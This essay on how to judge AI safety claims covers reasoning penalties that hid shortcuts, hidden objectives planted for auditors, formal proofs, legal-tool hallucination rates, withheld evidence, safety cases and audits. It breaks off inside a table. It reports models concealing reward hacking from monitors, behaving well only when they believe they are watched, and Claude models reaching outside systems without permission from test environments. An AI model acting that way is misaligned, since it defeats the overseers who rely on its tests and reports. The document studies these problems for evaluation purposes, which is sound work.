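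The 61% is a fall in the use of the words that Google counted, not in cheating or even in the number of shortcuts that the model discussed. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, then for every 100 at the start (about 11 silent and 89 discussed) there would be 126 by the end (about 46 silent and 80 discussed). Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. Discussed ones would have fallen by only about 10%, which is too little to explain most of the fall in the counted words.

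Google also had a comparable run from after it changed the penalty so that it no longer took the reasoning into account. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. It is still a single small run, and the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are not confirmed cases of cheating. But Google would have drawn the wrong conclusion if it had looked only at the reasoning.

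A company that advertises "61% fewer signs of cheating in our model's reasoning" should therefore say whether anything in training rewarded or punished that reasoning, and whether cheating in the solutions also fell. Claims about evaluation awareness need the same detail, because "Our model rarely mentions being tested" could describe a model that seldom recognises tests or one that has learned not to mention them.

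### Planting an objective for auditors to find

Planting a hidden objective in a model makes claims such as "Our trading agent has no hidden goals" partly testable. Auditors who don't know the objective might question the model, search its training data or examine its internal activity. The team that planted it can then count how often the auditors are right.

For example, a team could prepare twenty copies of a model and give ten of them different hidden objectives, such as steering travellers towards one airline. The other ten would be left unchanged, because auditors who expect to find something may report hidden objectives in every model. Suppose the auditors identify eight of the ten objectives and raise no false alarms. If a buyer thought there was a 10% chance that a new model had a hidden objective of this kind, a clean audit by the same people would lower that estimate to 0.02 /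 (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2.2%.

Ten models is a small sample, though, and eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. At 44%, a clean audit would lower the buyer's suspicion only to about 6%. The success rate also applies only to the kind of access the auditors had. If auditors succeed by searching the training data, their success is little evidence of what a customer could discover by chatting with the product.

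The same approach can check internal measurements. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They could tell that the method had uncovered the difference because they had put it there, but nobody has a known answer to check against for an ordinary commercial model.

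### Do the results carry over to objectives that nobody planted?

An auditor who can't find planted objectives can't credibly claim to find natural ones. Success at finding planted objectives is harder to interpret. Researchers usually plant an objective with a short burst of extra training on a finished model, which may leave unusually clear traces. An objective that arose over months of ordinary training could be vaguer, harder to separate from useful skills, and impossible to sum up in a sentence. On the other hand, researchers can train a model to conceal its planted objective, which may make the objective harder to find than any that arises by accident.

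*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) tries to narrow the difference by giving a model certain traits without showing it any examples of scheming. The model came to behave differently depending on whether it believed it was supervised. It sometimes followed a policy when it thought it was being monitored, mostly for reasons to do with the monitoring, and never followed it when it thought it was not. Further training on a reward that did not favour scheming strengthened this pattern.

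This is closer to a natural case than a scripted objective, and it's worrying that ordinary-looking rewards could amplify such behaviour. But the researchers still chose the traits and worded the tasks to elicit plenty of scheming. The initial difference was clear in two of the three environments and marginal in the third. So the study shows that conditional good behaviour can grow without anyone scripting it, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in commercial models. An audit that caught this model would be more credible than one that caught only scripted objectives.

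Anthropic's August risk report treats evidence of this sort cautiously. The company argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, the particular way it trained the current ones, its alignment assessment, and its experience with "adversarially-designed training processes". By itself, the last of these supports only "somewhat unlikely".

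Four lines of evidence are better than one if they can't all be wrong for the same reason. Here, two of them might be, because earlier models may also have behaved better when they recognised tests. If so, their clean test results and the new model's clean assessment could both be misleading. The record of earlier models in real use helps because it doesn't depend on tests.

### Comparing tests with real use

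A developer can measure the effect of testing directly by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in production. Hsu and Arnesen did this by matching test situations to production decisions that called for a similar judgement, and OpenAI is starting to track the difference between the two. The comparison is reliable only if the situations are well matched. Test designers favour hard cases, so a model could score worse in tests simply because the cases are harder.

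A new model has no record of real use, but its developer can imitate one. OpenAI takes conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying details, keeps the opening of each and has the new model continue from there. The openings come from real users, so they contain fewer signs of a test. They also reflect what people ask, which fixed benchmark prompts often don't. The method works less well for dangerous behaviour that no earlier user has provoked.

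Past failures are another source of realistic tests. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and built new tests from the failures. It found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. Most benchmarks lack this link between scores and behaviour in production, and readers could ask a company that cites its own test scores to show it.

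Outsiders can rarely check any of this because, as OpenAI points out, real conversations are private, so the most informative evidence about a model is often available only to the company that built it. A buyer can still run a smaller version. A bank could give its assistant the same account requests with no mention of a test, with a line saying it is in a privacy test, and with a line saying it is in a speed test. It could then compare how often the assistant leaks private information in each case with how often it does so in a sample of the bank's own customer chats. A seller who claims that the assistant behaves the same way in all four cases should be willing to say how large a difference would disprove the claim.

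## What does a claimed guarantee or proof cover?

A proof covers only the property someone wrote down, for the system they described, under the assumptions they made. Within those limits it can be much stronger than a test, because it applies to every case, not just those a tester tried. Claims such as "provably safe" usually omit these limits.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. It needs a specification of that property and a model of the system and the relevant parts of its surroundings. The proof shows that anything behaving as the model describes will satisfy the specification. A small program called a proof checker normally checks every step, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. But the checker doesn't test whether the model matches the real world or whether the specification matches what people wanted, so readers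 still have to trust both.

### A sound proof and an injured worker

Suppose a company sells a warehouse robot as "provably safe". Its specification is that the robot never touches a person while moving. Its model makes four assumptions:

- The robot never goes faster than 2 metres per second.
- Its sensor detects every person by the time they are 2 metres away.
- The brakes take effect within 0.25 seconds, then slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second.
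- People stand still.

The robot brakes as soon as it detects someone. Before the brakes take effect, it travels at most 2 × 0.25, or 0.5 metres. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which here is at most 4/4, or 1 metre. The robot therefore always stops within 1.5 metres, at least half a metre short of the person. This proof is sound and covers every speed up to the limit, which no number of test runs could do.

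Then somebody spills water, and on the wet floor the brakes slow the robot by only 1 metre per second every second. The robot now needs 2.5 metres to stop, so it hits the person at 1 metre per second. The proof is still correct, since it only established what happens when the brakes work as assumed, and the model left out wet floors.

The next day the floor is dry and all four assumptions hold. The robot brakes hard for a worker and stops half a metre away, but a heavy box slides off the top and breaks the worker's foot. The robot met its specification because it touched nobody, but the specification didn't cover the load.

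The company can fix both problems by making the robot brake at 3 metres and adding a requirement about boxes. But someone has to think of the problems first, and the proof checker won't help with that.

### What real proofs have left out

Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The blogger removed the theorems from the code so that the Claude agent testing it wouldn't know it was verified. The agent ran more than 105 million trials.

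The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it could crash the program with a 156-byte archive labelled as containing several billion gigabytes, because nobody had proved anything about the part that reads archives. It also found a memory error in the software that runs every program written in Lean, the language of the proofs. Every Lean proof about a running program assumes that this software works.

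The compression theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because a program that left files unchanged would satisfy it. lean-zip does have other theorems about its compression method. Still, surviving 105 million trials is impressive for this kind of software, and bugs in parts the proofs didn't cover don't make the proofs worthless.

Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, describes how such a gap led to a $292 million loss at KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, in April 2026. Every audited component on the blockchain worked as specified, but the attack came through the operational systems around them.

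Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". An announcement about SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computer program ran correctly, included a promise to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips". Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explains that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. A customer who heard only that SP1 Hypercube was "formally verified" could easily have thought the verification covered the whole system.

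AI has made proofs much easier to write, which makes the specification more important. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck is now choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google report roughly 6.5 million lines of proof about the software behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. A program checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them, but people still have to get the specifications and processor descriptions right.

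### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about an AI system's effects on the world, as well as about software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

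*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines its guarantees "relative to the world model", so it does not promise that nothing can go wrong. The strongest guarantee would be a proof that the system meets its specification for every input. A weaker one would be a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation or, where that is out of reach, an estimate of the limit that improves with more computing power. The paper calls for a world model that covers all relevant future effects and, if feasible, errs on the side of caution. For a warehouse robot, that might mean assuming that every floor is wet. The specification should reflect how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.

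The case for proofs begins with the weaknesses of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got round its safeguards within a day. Even a long record of safe behaviour may be a poor guide to future behaviour, because powerful AI is likely to change the conditions it works in.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding a system instead of only testing it, but a weaker one for proofs, since engineers achieved that improvement without proving that bridges would never collapse.

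Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to build it so that it provably satisfies human requirements. In their view, an AGI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, so people can build precise "guardrails" around its actions. People could require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. The proof might be very hard to find, but checking it would take little computation and wouldn't require trusting the AI.

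Tegmark and Omohundro also distinguish a world in which AGI turns out to be safe from one in which people have extremely high confidence that it is safe. Someone who expects AGI to go well could still want that confidence. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests making AGI illegal unless its developers can put quantitative limits on its risk, much as countries require of drug developers. As a toy example of what is possible, he describes extracting the method a neural network had learned for adding numbers, turning it into ordinary code, and proving that the code adds all numbers correctly.

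### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that formal proofs won't provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but they proved only that software bugs wouldn't make the landing fail, not that it would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Removing all of that software risk would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

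The threats that worry people most are harder to model than a landing. Proving that a DNA synthesizer can't make anything harmful would require predicting what any sequence might do to a human body. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A model also needs data on its starting conditions, and mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

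Even a perfect proof might describe a different machine from the one a customer receives. Dickson thinks buyers would need intensive, continuous inspections to rule this out, and that a person using a chatbot over the internet can't check at all. Abraham and Bucknall found the same problem with ordinary test results.

One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than the real one. The actual suggestion was a synthesizer that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which needs no simulation of a human body. The reader also complained that Dickson never engaged with the specific approach of Dalrymple and colleagues. This is a fair criticism, but if the narrower guarantee works by checking orders against a list of known pathogens, it won't stop someone from making a new one.

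In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but not the conclusion. He argued that physicists already have a complete account of the laws behind everyday phenomena, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Another commenter objected that engineers don't derive their models from fundamental physics, but use different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and often fill the gaps with measurements. The objection seems right to the extent that a proof needs a usable model, which knowing the basic laws doesn't provide.

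The main difficulty may be specifying a program's effects on the outside world, as a commenter who likes verified software pointed out. A programmer can prove that a program resists a large class of attacks, because the proof is about the program itself. It is far harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, because the specification would have to describe every system the program might affect. Specifying its effects on biology would be much harder still.

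Omohundro focuses on the easier kind of proof. He wants to protect infrastructure, including the hardware AI runs on, from attacks by AI, so that people can put hard limits on it. Another commenter called this a useful supplement to alignment but at best a partial solution, because an AGI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge".

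Omohundro and Dickson also disagreed about how soon AI could help. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026, and AI systems now write millions of lines of proof about real software. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and doubted only that it would help with modelling bodies, minds and societies before it was too late. Proofs about software don't settle whether AI can help with that modelling in time.

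### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme, has changed direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, started it in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its original goals were to show that leading AI systems could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

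ARIA (2025) explained in November why it had dropped a planned machine-learning project. Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected, because he expected ordinary AI progress to deliver many of the capabilities soon anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, says that the £18 million set aside for the project went to verification tools instead. She adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

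ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its first area of application is cybersecurity. Its funding page invites further applications, which ARIA reviews in quarterly batches.

This is a sensible response to fast progress in AI, but it changes what the programme can be evidence for. A startup that cites ARIA's funding to show that "provably safe AI" is coming should say whether it means AI with proven behaviour or AI that writes proofs about other software. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports building verified tools with AI but warns that they are no substitute for working on AI safety.

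### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives a good example of a guarantee with clear limits. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, had Claude write proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of varied inputs to find crashes.

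According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 fuzz tests. Each proof establishes that a compiled test program will exit normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check written into the code), on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so running the tests could never cover them all.

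The proofs apply to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory on RISC-V, one family of processors, and rely on a model of how the Linux operating system behaves. They don't cover larger inputs, other processors or other entry points to the same library. A library could also satisfy a no-crash specification and still give wrong answers, as an image library would if it turned every photograph black.

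OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. It adds that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. Where Claude had to change a library before it could prove anything, the guarantee covers the repaired version and doesn't help people who still run the old one.

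Anthropic opens its post by saying that we need ways to prove that code is "free of bugs", and that formal verification could provide them. The proofs cover much less. "Proved not to crash on these 239 tests" is an accurate summary of the work, while "123 bug-free libraries" would be an unsubstantiated claim.

The proofs also give no evidence about how Claude behaves. A checker called Rocq verified every step, so the results would hold even if Claude were badly misaligned. If Anthropic proved that the software running Claude never crashes, the proof would be equally true of a model that told people to mix bleach with ammonia, because that software mostly multiplies large tables of numbers.

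A language model's output depends on billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read as a list of rules. Tegmark's adding network was an easier case because its method was simple and "adds correctly" has an exact definition, while nobody has defined "gives harmful advice" as exactly. Whether a reply does harm can also depend on what people do with it. Dickson points out that even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context.

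### What Rice's theorem rules out

Sceptics sometimes argue that computer science makes proofs about AI impossible, often with Rice's theorem (1953) in mind. Under this theorem, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Suppose a company claims its scanner can always tell whether a program will ever print a certain password. Take any program P and write a new one that runs P with its output switched off, then prints the password. The new program prints the password if and only if P finishes. The company could therefore use the scanner to find out whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so the scanner can't work as claimed.

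This doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. A program that can print only "yes" or "no" provably never prints the password. A real verifier can also return "don't know", and a cautious company can refuse to run any program that gets this result. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for some programs it could not prove anything about, as one would expect if the method works often but not always. Omohundro likewise said of Turing's result that "we don't need to verify general software", because engineers can design software that is possible to verify.

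The theorem applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A language model that accepts a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle one could check them all. In practice, there are far too many to check, and nobody knows how to specify most of what we want from the replies.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further than Rice and argues that proving a safe system to be safe "would still be impossible". It relies partly on some researchers' intuition that nobody can prove anything interesting about an extremely complex system. The proofs about Signal are some evidence against this, since they cover complicated software in real use. Its other point, that mathematical guarantees are impossible for adaptive systems in unpredictable environments, is harder to dismiss and is close to Dickson's. A seller's claim to have proved one property of one program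 is worth examining, unlike a claim to offer a scanner that infallibly detects any unsafe program.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Sellers also make absolute claims without proof. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations from its AI research tool, and Thomson Reuters said its tools avoided hallucinations. These tools search a database of legal documents and have a language model write an answer based on the results. This should make the model invent less, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will describe the documents correctly.

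Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study led from Stanford University. They wrote 202 legal questions and registered their plan before testing. Some were ordinary research questions, while others asked about a particular court or a simple fact, or contained a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

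Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, on about 33%. GPT-4, a general-purpose model with no access to a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. The legal tools did better than GPT-4 but were far from free of hallucinations. A low hallucination rate could also hide unhelpfulness, since Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. These results describe products from 2024 and may not reflect current error rates.

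Lexis+ AI once based an answer about abortion law on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case, so a link to it would satisfy a promise that linked citations are real, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would have got the law wrong. LexisNexis defended its advertising by saying it had promised reliable linked citations, not perfect answers. It also said its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination.

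Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study, in 2024, had tested Ask Practical Law AI on questions better suited to Westlaw. The researchers said the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool did worse. Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests had found about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. That figure and the study's could both be right, because the researchers included questions designed to be difficult. But even 90% accuracy is incompatible with a plain reading of "avoids hallucinations".

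In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI found that ChatGPT and three specialist legal tools all scored higher overall than human lawyers. Neither Lexis+ AI nor Westlaw took part, so the results don't show how much those products have improved. If either company repeated the 202 questions and found no hallucinations, the rule of three would support a rate below about 1.5% on questions of that kind. That would be a very good result, but it wouldn't show that the product is "hallucination-free".

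## What is a claim worth when its evidence is withheld?

If a company withholds the evidence for a safety claim, readers have only the company's word for it. The claim may be true and the evidence may be excellent, but outsiders can't tell. They should rely on the claim only as far as independent reviewers have examined the evidence and reported what they found.

Companies sometimes have good reasons for withholding evidence. Suppose a developer says its model gives novices no meaningful help in making biological weapons, and that it tested this with 300 questions about the hardest steps. Publishing the questions and correct answers would show an attacker which steps are hardest and how to do them. It could also spoil the test, because later models might learn the answers in training.

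If the developer publishes only the score, though, outsiders can't interpret it. A model that got 290 of the 300 questions wrong might have learned very little biology, or it might have refused 290 times and would have answered correctly after a simple jailbreak.

### What developers leave out

Vishwarupe and colleagues list what an outsider would need in order to check five common types of claim, and what is usually missing:

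| Claim | Needed to check it | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful requests | The requests, the model version and the grading rules | The requests, the graders' instructions and the reason for the pass mark |
| Training cut toxic replies by 80% | The original model, the training setup and the test | The system that scored replies during training, and the test |
| Outside testers found no serious help with weapons | The testing method and the threshold for "serious" | The method and the reason for the threshold |
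| The model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts | The jailbreaks, the grading rules and the model version | The jailbreaks and the grading rules |
| The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, the method and the assessors' qualifications | A clear method and any independent access |

The first row is too pessimistic about public benchmarks such as HarmBench, whose requests anyone can download.

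In most of machine learning, researchers expect more important claims to come with more disclosure, but the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this an "evidential inversion". Outsiders who doubt an image-recognition result can usually get the code, the trained model and the test set, but those who doubt a conclusion about a model's risk to society get almost no evidence they can trace.

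This is plausible, but Vishwarupe and colleagues did not measure it. They rated the types of claim themselves instead of trying to reproduce a sample of the claims. Part of the pattern also comes from the subject, since nobody can rerun a judgement such as "The risk to society is acceptable" the way they can rerun a test.

### Shrinking the claim to fit the evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues want conference authors to list every safety claim in a paper and assign each a disclosure tier. The default is the public tier, where authors release everything needed to rerun the test and the claim gets full weight.

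If publication would create a real risk, authors can use the controlled tier, in which a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material. The public gets a summary, the reasons for any redactions and a statement of what the reviewers examined. A claim reviewed this way has strong but qualified support.

The restricted tier is for evidence that even a confidential panel can't see. Authors must explain why the panel can't see it, and must narrow the claim to what the evidence can support. For example, "Our model is below the danger threshold for biological weapons" might become "Our own tests, which no outsider has reviewed, found no serious help with biological weapons." Readers can treat the narrower claim as background, but it can't justify a release.

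An invented submission about a model called Frontier-7B illustrates the tiers. Its title credits refusal training with bringing the model's help with weapons below a critical threshold. The panel sees all 2,400 test prompts in confidence and finds adequate support, with caveats, for the claim that the model is below the threshold. One caveat is that the automated judge disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a sample. At that rate, about 190 of the 2,400 verdicts would be in doubt, which could matter a lot if the model was close to the threshold.

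The submission also has to state which version of the model the authors tested, which reveals a problem the panel doesn't mention. The authors had relaxed the model's refusals for the test. If the model stays below the threshold even then, refusal training may not be what keeps it there. So the title could be wrong even if the test result is right, and a reader could notice this without seeing the prompts.

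The shrinking rule is a good guide to what outsiders should believe, but is less useful for deciding how to act. Suppose a developer says secret tests show that its model *could* help people make weapons, so it will restrict access. The rule would shrink this claim too. But restricting a harmless model wastes money and time, while releasing a dangerous one could get people killed, so weak evidence may justify caution. A warning is also more credible if it costs the company sales, although "too powerful to release" can be good advertising.

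### Objections to the tiers

One objection is that some safety tests are too dangerous to release. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that the controlled tier doesn't require release, and that ethics boards already review confidential medical data. Another objection is that reviewers may leak the material or, since few people are qualified, be too close to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose logging all access and excluding academics with recent funding from leading developers and anyone who has written a paper with the authors in the past five years.

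A third objection is that a reproducible test may still provide little evidence about real use. They accept this, but argue that stating exactly what was tested at least lets readers see where the uncertainty comes from.

Companies might also avoid the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that being unable to satisfy even a confidential panel "is information about the claim". This is only partly convincing, because most claims that buyers see are in system cards and sales material, which no conference reviews. A company might also refuse because it fears theft, not because its evidence is weak. And the proposed pilot would cover at most five papers per conference, each taking 40 to 60 hours of reviewers' time, so it could handle only a small share of safety claims.

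### The Claude Mythos Preview risk report

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how much outsiders may be unable to check even when a developer is fairly open. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk report, and the UK's AI Security Institute and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. Yet Vishwarupe and colleagues report that key sections of the risk report remain redacted, that the capability tests rely substantially on internal methods, and that outsiders can't reproduce the results behind the safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this case because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure they could find.

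Outsiders may still have read a redacted passage. Anthropic's policy commits it to keeping redactions to a minimum and giving external reviewers a private version. A reader should ask whether reviewers saw the redacted sections and have said publicly that those sections support the conclusion. If they have, the claim belongs roughly in the controlled tier. Otherwise, any conclusion that depends on those sections should be read only as "Anthropic believes this on the basis of its own tests."

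Vishwarupe and colleagues don't say which conclusions depend on the redacted sections. Their example is good evidence that outsiders can't fully check the report, but not that its conclusions are wrong.

### Checking the Transparency Index

Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. They report that the average score was 40 out of 100, that six developers scored zero for "model information", and that no developer adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests. Each figure matches either *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) or the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

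However, two of these figures are of little use for judging safety claims. The six developers that scored zero on "model information" are Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. That category covers matters such as a model's size and architecture, so a developer could publish every detail of its safety tests and still score zero. The overlap indicator concerns capability tests. More relevantly, Wan and colleagues found that developers often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations, and that only some let third parties test a model before release.

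Vishwarupe and colleagues also say the score fell by 9 points for "weighted-average flagship developers". The Index reports a fall of about 17 points, from 58 in 2024. The smaller figure may come from leaving out the four companies the Index first scored in 2025. The other nine averaged about 49, which is 9 points below 58.

Neither number measures how much more secretive companies became. Stanford CRFM changed the indicators in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy, so scores could fall even if companies disclosed the same things. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

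A high score isn't evidence of safety either. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the Index's history, shows that a company can disclose a great deal, but not that IBM's models behave well.

### Safety cases

A company can publish its reasoning even when it can't publish all its evidence. It can do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument explains why those facts support the claim.

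Here is a fragment of an invented safety case for a chemistry assistant:

- Claim: The assistant doesn't give novices meaningful help in making a nerve agent.
- Argument: If novices do no better with the assistant than with a search engine, it isn't giving them meaningful help.
- Evidence: In a trial, 20 novices used the assistant and 20 used a search engine to attempt a harmless procedure of similar difficulty. Two people in each group succeeded.

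The fragment looks convincing until someone looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail even if the evidence is accurate.

| Defeater | The company's response |
|---|---|
| Users might jailbreak the assistant, which the novices didn't try | It repeats the trial with refusals switched off |
| The harmless procedure might be a poor substitute | It asks two outside chemists to compare the procedures |
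| An update might make the assistant more capable | It limits the claim to version 2 |
| The trial might be too small | None yet |

The last defeater is serious because, if the assistant raised the success rate from 10% to 25%, there would still be about a 9% chance that two or fewer of the 20 novices succeeded. Until the company runs a larger trial, it can honestly say only that a small trial found no sign of meaningful help from version 2.

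The company could publish all of this without revealing the procedure. Readers could then look for flaws in the argument that the company had missed. For example, the novices may have had one afternoon, while an attacker could have months. Reviewers bound by confidentiality could check the evidence itself.

Lee and colleagues' taxonomy helps readers see what a safety case relies on. It classifies claims as assertion-based, constraint-based or capability-based, and arguments as demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based or normative. It sorts evidence into seven families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational and model-based. The categories can overlap. The chemistry fragment makes a capability-based claim and supports it with a comparative argument and empirical evidence.

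A reader who recognises an argument as comparative knows to examine the baseline. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare AI with existing systems that nobody certified as safe. "No worse than a search engine" is reassuring only if what novices can do with a search engine is acceptable. But the taxonomy doesn't show whether a particular argument is good.

Safety cases for AI go out of date more easily than those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. A company that builds on another developer's model also may not control when that model changes, so its safety case could describe a system that no longer exists.

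### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type already had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Many involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, so preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. About 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

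If an AI company has already announced a release date, the people writing its safety case know which conclusion everyone expects and could easily write to support it. A reader should look for signs that the work could have changed the outcome, such as a delayed release, a safeguard added because someone found a reason to doubt the argument, or a claim that became narrower between drafts. A long safety case that lists no open problems is not a good sign when the developers only partly understand the system.

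### What makes an outside review informative

An outside review can reveal problems that a company missed or ignored, but "independently reviewed" could describe anything from a week of prompting to years of inspections. A review's value depends largely on how much access the reviewers had, how independent they were, how free they were to publish, and what they examined.

Reviewers need enough access to check the particular claim. Prompting a model can reveal whether it leaks customers' details, but not whether the company reported all its test results. A company can give reviewers deep access without handing over trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests methods from other industries, such as letting reviewers work at the company's offices under strict confidentiality agreements.

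A reviewer can't easily be independent when the company chooses and pays them, because a reviewer who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. These safeguards are sensible even though several of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and may benefit if companies buy more audits.

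Reviewers' freedom to publish matters because companies can otherwise release only the favourable reviews. Suppose a review has a 50% chance of missing the problem in an unsafe model, while a safe model always passes. If the company must publish the result of a single review, a pass doubles the odds that the model is safe. If it can commission three independent reviews and publish only a favourable one, an unsafe model has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one pass, so a published pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.14.

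The scope of an audit also has to match the claim. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's practices as a whole, including models that only its staff use. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. An audit limited to the product on sale could have missed the weaknesses in those test environments.

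Brundage and colleagues combine these considerations into four levels of assurance:

| Level | Typical time and access | Can catch | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Auditors query the model, read some documents and interview key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and basic failures of safeguards | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
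| 2, moderate | Months. Auditors also see samples of logs and training data, and can remove safeguards | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
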